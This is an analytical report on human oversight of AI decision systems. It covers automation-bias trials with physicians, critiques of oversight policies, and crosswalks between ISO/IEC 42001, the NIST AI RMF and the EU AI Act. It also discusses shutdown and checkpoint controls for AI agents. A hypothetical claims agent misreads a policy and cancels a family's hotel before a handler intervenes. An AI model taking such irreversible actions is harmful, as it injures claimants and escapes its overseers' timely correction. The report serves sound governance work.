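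Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both groups had access to AI, so the trial measures the harm from bad advice, not the overall effect of using AI. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

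The result is partly encouraging, although it is usually read as a failure of human oversight. Physicians given flawed advice still named the right diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If they matched the other group on the three cases without errors, they were right in about 62% of the flawed ones. Someone who accepted every recommendation would presumably have got most of those wrong. However, some of the correct diagnoses in the flawed cases must have come from physicians who never looked at the advice, and a hospital could not recommend that as a method of review.

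Supporting evidence can make people easier to mislead. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians improved from 70.8% to 82.6% accuracy with a language model. When the advice came with a citation that supported it, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time instead of 92%. The physicians themselves judged whether the citations were supportive, so some may have given that rating because they already agreed with the advice.

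Taken at face value, these figures imply that a supporting citation helps only if the model is right in more than 57% of the cases where it and the physician disagree. The citation adds 43 percentage points when the model is right and the physician was wrong, and takes away 57 when the model is wrong and the physician was right. A good model would easily exceed that threshold, but an organisation that uses citations as a safeguard against a poor model would do more harm than good.

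*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computational pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but did appear to make it more severe. The sample contained few cases of the bias, so the study may have been too small to detect a change in frequency.

### Does the reviewer improve on the AI?

Many of these experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't, which shows whether AI helps the person. Justifying oversight requires comparing the AI alone to the AI with a reviewer.

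The evidence on whether human-AI teams outperform the AI alone is discouraging. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) randomised 70 clinicians to different ways of working with AI. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but the teams did not necessarily beat the AI alone. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* says more generally that people have trouble telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones and sometimes make accurate ones worse.

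But these are averages, and a hospital may care more about rare, dangerous mistakes than about average accuracy. A reviewer who prevents one fatal overdose is worthwhile even if they also make five trivial errors and lower the accuracy score. Reviewers also matter more when a system meets cases unlike those in its training data, which standard tests may not include. An organisation that relies on this argument should include such cases in its tests.

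### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend because a person will check the results. If the tool then harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who checked the results.

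Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reaches a similar conclusion. It lists 12 mistaken assumptions about automated decisions and the people who oversee them. The table gives five of them, with the cases the EDPS uses and a possible test for each.

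| Mistaken assumption | What happened | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers have the means to override | Advisers in Poland's employment service could override a profiling tool, but had heavy workloads, and some managers discouraged it | Compare override rates and workloads by office |
| Overseers have suitable intentions | Targets for Australia's Robodebt scheme put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy | Check targets and bonuses against the purpose of the review |
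| Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, simple explanations of wrong advice led to worse treatment choices | Measure catch rates with and without explanations |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge it | Measure the system's errors before any review |
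| The system hands over difficult cases | Babylon's symptom checker missed serious conditions, including heart attacks | Plant cases outside the intended use |

Green's objection is strongest against organisations that treat having a reviewer as proof of safety, such as a bank that lowers a system's risk tier because an underwriter signs the refusals. It is weaker against an organisation that has measured how well its reviewers perform and would withdraw the system if they failed. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, calls for the law to require such measurements.

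Tests don't address all of Green's concerns, because they don't assess the system's purpose. A handler may catch every refusal that departs from the insurer's policy and still not object to the policy when it is unfair. The interviews in the Joint Research Centre's study suggest that few employees would object. The people who decide whether to use the system should consider whether the policy is fair before anyone appoints a reviewer.

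### When review helps

Some changes do improve review. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

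The traffic light probably helped because it directed attention to particular cases, whereas a general warning applies to all of them. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't confirm this. The ratings also came from three other language models. If all three made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would be green and the physician would have even less reason to check the answer.

Training seems to work better when it exposes people directly to the system's errors. EDPS cites research in which such exposure reduced automation bias. This may be why a 20-hour course was not enough to protect the physicians in the 2025 trial, although the trial did not compare types of training. The insurer could use the errors missed last quarter as training files this quarter.

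EDPS also suggests asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the system's. Everett and colleagues' trial doesn't show that this order is clearly better, but it would give auditors a log of the reviewer's first opinion, the system's output and the final decision. From this, they can see how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the output and whether those changes improved the decision.

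Another option is the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks the decision. EDPS notes that two people who judge at the same time, without seeing each other's answers, are less likely to share a bias than two who work in sequence. Suppose either handler can reverse a refusal, and each reverses 70% of wrong refusals and 3% of correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they reverse 91% of wrong refusals and about 6% of correct ones.

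With 120 wrong refusals among 800, the second handler would catch about 25 more errors but add about 20 new ones, and the work would take twice the staff. That may still be worthwhile if the insurer considers a wrong refusal worse than a wrong payment. The insurer could also have a third, equally good handler decide the files on which the first two disagree. On the same assumptions, this would add about 90 files to the day's reading and lower the catch rate to about 78%, but it would almost eliminate mistaken reversals. However, all the handlers see the same screen, so if it leaves out the document that would expose a mistake, they will probably all miss it.

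## Gaps that remain when the standards are combined

An insurer can test every control it has without noticing that one is missing. Combining frameworks makes such a gap easier to overlook, because every row of the merged table has an entry and the compliance team may stop looking.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, by technical programme manager Vinod Dhiman, examines where such tables mislead. It compares ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI RMF and the EU AI Act using a five-layer taxonomy.

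| Layer | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI RMF | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Responsible management of AI | Trustworthy AI | Protection of health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Subject | The organisation's management system | The system and its context of use | Systems, and the parties that supply or use them |
| Idea of risk | Organisational risk plus impact assessment | Risk assessed in context | Legal tiers based on intended purpose |
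| Controls | Annex A | Four functions | Prohibitions and requirements |
| Evidence | Certificate, Statement of Applicability, audit trail | Risk registers, metrics, evaluations | Technical documents, logs, declarations of conformity |

The controls fall into eight domains: accountability; risk and impact assessment; data; transparency and records; human oversight; robustness, accuracy and security; monitoring; and suppliers and general-purpose AI. An organisation links each control to the provisions it is based on and to its evidence. If lawmakers postpone a deadline, the organisation should be able to update the date without rebuilding the rest.

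### Why a match can fail

Two provisions on the same subject may differ in legal force. Treating an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of compliance with the EU AI Act is, in Dhiman's words, "a category error with liability consequences".

The three frameworks may also govern different things. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation, the AI RMF to a process for managing risk, and the AI Act to a particular system. (The table above follows one of Dhiman's tables on the AI RMF, but another lists the framework's subject as the risk-management function.) A bank could have an excellent company-wide policy on training reviewers and still run a credit-scoring system that no reviewer can interrupt. The policy would count towards the ISO requirement but would not provide the stop function that Article 14 requires.

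The third difference is what counts as risk. Credit scoring is on the AI Act's high-risk list, so it stays high-risk even if a bank's own measurements find little harm. Conversely, the home insurer's claims system probably falls outside the list, even though a wrong refusal after a house fire could ruin a family. Dhiman would record the legal, contextual and organisational risk assessments separately, which seems right because an average of the three would be useless.

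Dhiman's table is broad, and its row on human oversight leaves out a lot. The row matches Article 14 with the "human-AI configuration" and GOVERN on the NIST side, and with "Annex A oversight controls" on the ISO side. No control in Annex A has human oversight in its title, so the reader has to guess which ones Dhiman means. The row also omits MAP 3.5. The table lists the MANAGE function only under monitoring, so a manager who read only the oversight row would find nothing about switching a system off.

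One of Dhiman's worked examples, a tool that sorts medical scans for a radiologist, has a similar problem. Dhiman treats oversight as satisfied because the radiologist "remains the decision-maker". That oversight covers the diagnosis but, as with the hospital's head scans, not the order in which the scans are read.

### When nobody is both able and obliged to intervene

On a Friday evening, the provider of the insurer's claims system installs an update that makes it misread photographed receipts. At 9 p.m. on Saturday, the insurer's supervisor notices that refusals are rising. The insurer is responsible to its claimants for those refusals, but only the provider can restore the old version or switch off the service, which runs on the provider's computers. The contract requires the provider to act at weekends only when the service is down, and it is still running. The system produces about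 14,600 more outputs in the 35 hours before support reopens at 8 a.m. on Monday.

Both companies could have good documentation for MANAGE 2.4, since the provider has a shutdown mechanism and the insurer has a person responsible for using it. Under A.10.2, they would divide their responsibilities, but they could do so without checking that each has the means to carry out its share.

Dhiman recommends a single inventory of AI systems and a RACI chart that covers providers and deployers. The chart records who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. This is a good start, but the chart needs another column for what people need in order to act, including the login, the telephone number and the hours when someone will answer.

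The best remedy is a switch that the insurer can use without the provider's help to send new claims to handlers, along with a way to hold unsent letters. The contract can then cover what the insurer can't do alone, such as restoring the previous version within two hours at any time of the week. The two companies should rehearse this together, preferably on a Saturday.

This is harder if the provider built its product on another company's language model. A change to that model could cause the fault, and neither the insurer nor the provider could reverse the change. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clarifying responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. For now, the parties have to settle these responsibilities by contract.

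### Information that never reaches the claimant

A claimant's kitchen ceiling collapses. The claims handler's screen shows "gradual deterioration, 0.83" beside a sentence from the surveyor's report about long-standing damp. The handler knows how to read the score, agrees with it and signs. The claimant gets a letter saying the policy does not cover the loss.

The insurer has informed its user, as A.8.2 requires, but the letter does not quote the surveyor's sentence. If it did, the claimant would be the person most likely to notice that the sentence was about the bathroom.

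Sending the claimant a copy of the screen wouldn't be much better. The claimant couldn't interpret the score without training, and the file may contain fraud checks or details about other people. The claimant needs a separately designed letter that explains which fact decided the claim, which policy term the insurer applied to it, and how to reach someone who can reverse the decision.

Public documentation doesn't fill the gap either. In July, NIST released draft guidance and templates for public-facing AI documents, and it plans to give a later draft to a standards organisation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). Such a document could describe the claims system's purpose and general performance to the claimant, but it could not show that the insurer had confused two rooms.

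None of Dhiman's eight domains covers appeals. The transparency domain consists of technical documents, logs, information for deployers and general disclosure duties. The table also omits Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. An organisation that uses the taxonomy should add a ninth domain for the people its decisions affect. This domain would include MEASURE 3.3, A.8.3 and any appeal rights in sector law. The evidence would include the letters, the results of appeals and proof that staff passed corrections to whoever maintains the system.

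The insurer could test its refusal letters as it tests its handlers, by giving 20 anonymised letters to people outside the company and asking which fact they would dispute and whom they would contact. If they could answer for only six of the letters, the insurer would know that most claimants could not use its appeals process, however well its reviewers handled appeals.

### Mappings that go out of date

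When Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act, any link from a company's ISO/IEC 42001 controls to the Act's legal defence became obsolete. The repeal did not change the company's certificate or controls, so nothing inside the company would have prompted anyone to remove the link.

A clause that changes meaning but keeps its number is more dangerous than a renumbered clause, which is the easiest change to catch because somebody eventually follows the old number and finds the wrong text. If NIST edits GOVERN 3.2 in its revision of the AI RMF but keeps its number, every link to that subcategory will still appear to work.

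The terms regulators use can also change. State laws, contracts and suppliers' questionnaires mostly still use "AI", but a bank that searched for "AI" in the titles of regulators' announcements would have missed the OCC's November framework on "super intelligence". The two terms may also stop covering the same systems. According to Dickey, the September order gave the president's science and technology assistant 60 days to propose a statutory definition of the new term and possible changes to existing references to AI. That period ended on 28 November.

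The more sources a mapping has, the faster it goes out of date. Suppose each source has a 25% chance of revision in any year, independently of the others. A mapping to one source then has a 56% chance (0.75²) of lasting two years without a source revision, while a mapping to three has an 18% chance (0.75⁶). A revision may affect only some rows of the mapping, but someone has to check which ones.

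Dhiman accepts that the detailed mappings will need periodic revision but expects the eight domains to stay the same. They probably will, but that offers little protection against outdated mappings, because "Human oversight" would still be a sensible heading even if half the clause numbers under it were wrong.

A better safeguard is to store each link with the edition and exact wording of each source, the date of the last check and the person responsible. When a new edition appears, software can compare the wording and list the links that need attention, and an expert can decide whether the change matters. Dhiman has published a machine-readable crosswalk with version control, which makes that comparison possible.

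NIST already maintains tools of this kind for cybersecurity. NIST's *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026) announces a guide to them, with examples of how AI can help people work with the reference data. The guide covers the Cybersecurity Framework, not the AI RMF, but the same approach would suit both.

### Agents that take many linked actions

An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal and chooses many of them itself. Suppose the insurer lets one handle burst-pipe claims from start to finish. The agent reads the policy, requests documents, books a surveyor, arranges or cancels temporary accommodation, and finally proposes a payment or a refusal.

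The AI system misreads the policy's end date at step 3, cancels a family's hotel at step 7, and proposes a refusal at step 20. The handler spots the wrong date and reverses the refusal. This would look like an exemplary override in any audit, but the hotel has already given the room to someone else.

Errors are more likely in long sequences of steps. If each of 20 steps has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of claims will contain at least one error. If a person had to approve every step, the insurer would need 4,000 approvals a day for 200 claims. At one minute each, that would occupy 12 handlers with six productive hours a day, and most of them would no longer be reading carefully by the afternoon.

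If only two of the 20 steps are hard to reverse, the insurer can require approval for those two and let the agent take the others. Six handlers could then spend five minutes on each of the 400 approvals. They would also need to see the steps that led to each request, because a handler who sees only "policy expired, cancel hotel" has no reason to refuse. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that checking outputs is not enough for agents, and that assessments should also cover how an agent plans, selects tools and changes its surroundings over a long sequence.

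The general frameworks offer little help with this. The AI RMF does not define agentic AI separately and covers agents under its broad definition of an AI system (*Mind The Gap*, 2026). *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) finds that organisations using NIST's generative AI profile still have to design their own register of agents, runtime limits and procedure for retiring agents. US banks' model-risk guidance excludes agents altogether, but the OCC's framework for examiners covers them. Organisations in any sector could use its suggestion, reported by Morrison Foerster, that a bank may document who or what can invoke a system, which data the system can access and which actions it could take.

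As of early 2026, "no consensus standards yet exist for agents", according to a slide in Schlenoff's keynote for an ANSI summit. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that a consortium has written a certification standard for agents, AIUC-1, with crosswalks to the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001.

### The Berkeley profile

The fullest extension of the AI RMF to agents comes from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. The centre published it in February 2026, with Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues as authors, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The centre had earlier published *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* by Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025).

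Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) describes what the agent profile adds to the subcategories on oversight:

- **MAP 3.5:** human checkpoints after a set period without supervision or a set number of calls to other software, or when a request falls outside the agent's scope.
- **GOVERN 1.7 and MANAGE 2.4:** automatic shutdown when the agent crosses a threshold, with manual shutdown as a last resort.

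The profile also recommends defining autonomy levels from L0 to L5 and giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. For the insurer, this improves on NIST's wording because it provides a trigger that MAP 3.5 lacks.

The Stanford article objects that the checkpoints assume separate actions that a person can review one at a time. By the time an agent reaches its fiftieth call, the article argues, the important decisions may lie behind it. It recommends approval before any sensitive action instead. It also points out that stopping one agent does not recall tasks already delegated to others, so a shutdown plan has to cover those too. (The article promotes its author's own catalogue of 48 controls.)

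The objection is right about checkpoints based on step counts. In the insurer's case, a checkpoint after ten steps would come three steps too late for the family in the hotel. The objection is less convincing about checkpoints based on scope, because a request outside the agent's scope can pause the agent before it acts. The insurer could require approval for the few steps it has identified as irreversible and add a periodic checkpoint for harm that builds up from small steps.

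### What NIST has published on agents

NIST has so far concentrated on security and identity. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, covers voluntary guidelines to support industry standards, open protocols, and research into how agents can prove who they are. In October, it continued a blog series on agent identity and authorisation with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Identity is essential for accountability because an investigator has to know which agent cancelled a hotel booking, for example, and on whose authority, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the cancellation was correct.

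NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is closer to oversight. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with limited supervision, though they may also apply to deployers. Several would work well at an insurer, including giving each agent a written scope, setting criteria for incident severity, running drills, and opening a channel for reports from outsiders the agent has affected.

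The definition of an incident is narrower than an insurer needs. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. If an agent with permission to cancel bookings cancelled the wrong one, the mistake would probably not count as an incident. The insurer should therefore record harmful mistakes within an agent's permissions as well as actions that exceed them.

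### Policy Cards

Rules for agents are easier to enforce if software can read them. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a structured file that accompanies a deployed agent and specifies what it may do. Each rule names an actor, an action, the thing acted on, a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation. The insurer's file might include these rules:

| Action | Condition | Effect | Evidence |
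|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a claim | Policy in force and amount up to £500 | Allow | Policy dates, amount |
| Cancel temporary accommodation | Always | Require escalation | Reason, earlier steps, handler's decision |
| Delete a claimant's documents | Always | Deny | Attempted action |

Exceptions need an approver, a justification and an expiry time. For example, after a storm, a manager could raise the payment limit to £1,500 for 72 hours. The file also contains reporting duties, monitoring rules, performance thresholds and links to the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. Version numbers let an auditor see which rules applied on the day of a disputed decision.

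A validator checks that the file is complete and consistent. For example, the organisation must keep logs for at least as long as the interval between reviews, so that reviewers can still examine them.

This is much more precise than a written policy, but the validation rules Mavračić describes do not compare the framework links with the standards, so a reference to a non-existent annex could pass. They also can't check whether £500 is a sensible limit. And the first rule would allow an agent to make ten payments of £499 unless somebody also writes a condition on the total.

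Mavračić presents the card partly as guidance for the agent to read and partly as input for separate enforcement software. An insurer should rely on the enforcement software for any irreversible action. If the booking system refuses to cancel a hotel booking without a handler's approval, the rule holds even when the agent misunderstands it.

### One control library or separate sector rules

Dhiman bases the case for a single library on how companies are organised. The security team works towards ISO certification, the engineers adopt the AI RMF and the lawyers read the AI Act, and each group builds its own inventory, risk register and oversight procedure. With one library, the company could keep a single log of reviewers' decisions and use it for an auditor, a customer and a regulator. The saving could be large, since the transport mapping's own estimate is nearly half the documents. Links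 from controls to their sources also help when a law is no longer in force, because the company can find the controls that existed only for that law.

The case for separate sector rules is that their effect depends mostly on their details. A company that sells decision software to US banks and California health insurers could write one control for both: "A competent person with authority to change the decision reviews each refusal." This control is reasonable, but it omits the deadline and the rules on reasons for refusal that apply to the banks. It also omits the licensed reviewer, shorter deadlines and named contact required of the health insurers.

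A customer could pass every audit of the shared control and still break both sets of rules. Regulators enforce the wording of their own rules, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that it complied with its own summary of them.

Applying the strictest rule everywhere would avoid some of these breaches, but at great expense. If the home insurer adopted the AI Act's two-person check for biometric matches, it would need about twice as many handlers, and its letters to claimants would not improve.

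A shared library also spreads mistakes, because if one team wrongly links a control to a legal duty, every department that uses the library inherits the error. Teams that work separately waste effort, but one may notice what another missed.

A shared core with the sector rules attached in their original wording works better. Dhiman's implementation model allows this, since it reuses common controls and sets legal details separately for each jurisdiction. The shared core can hold the inventory, training records, decision logs and drills for stopping the system. Deadlines, reviewers' qualifications and the content of notices should stay in separate entries, each with its own owner and test.

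It is still unknown whether this works better in practice, because Dhiman's taxonomy is conceptual and has had no field trial. Dhiman proposes to apply it to real systems and compare it with separate programmes, counting both the duplicated controls it removes and the gaps it detects. The gaps matter more, because if a bank used the library to eliminate 17 documents but lost the rule on reasons for refusal, the applicant would be worse off than under the duplication.
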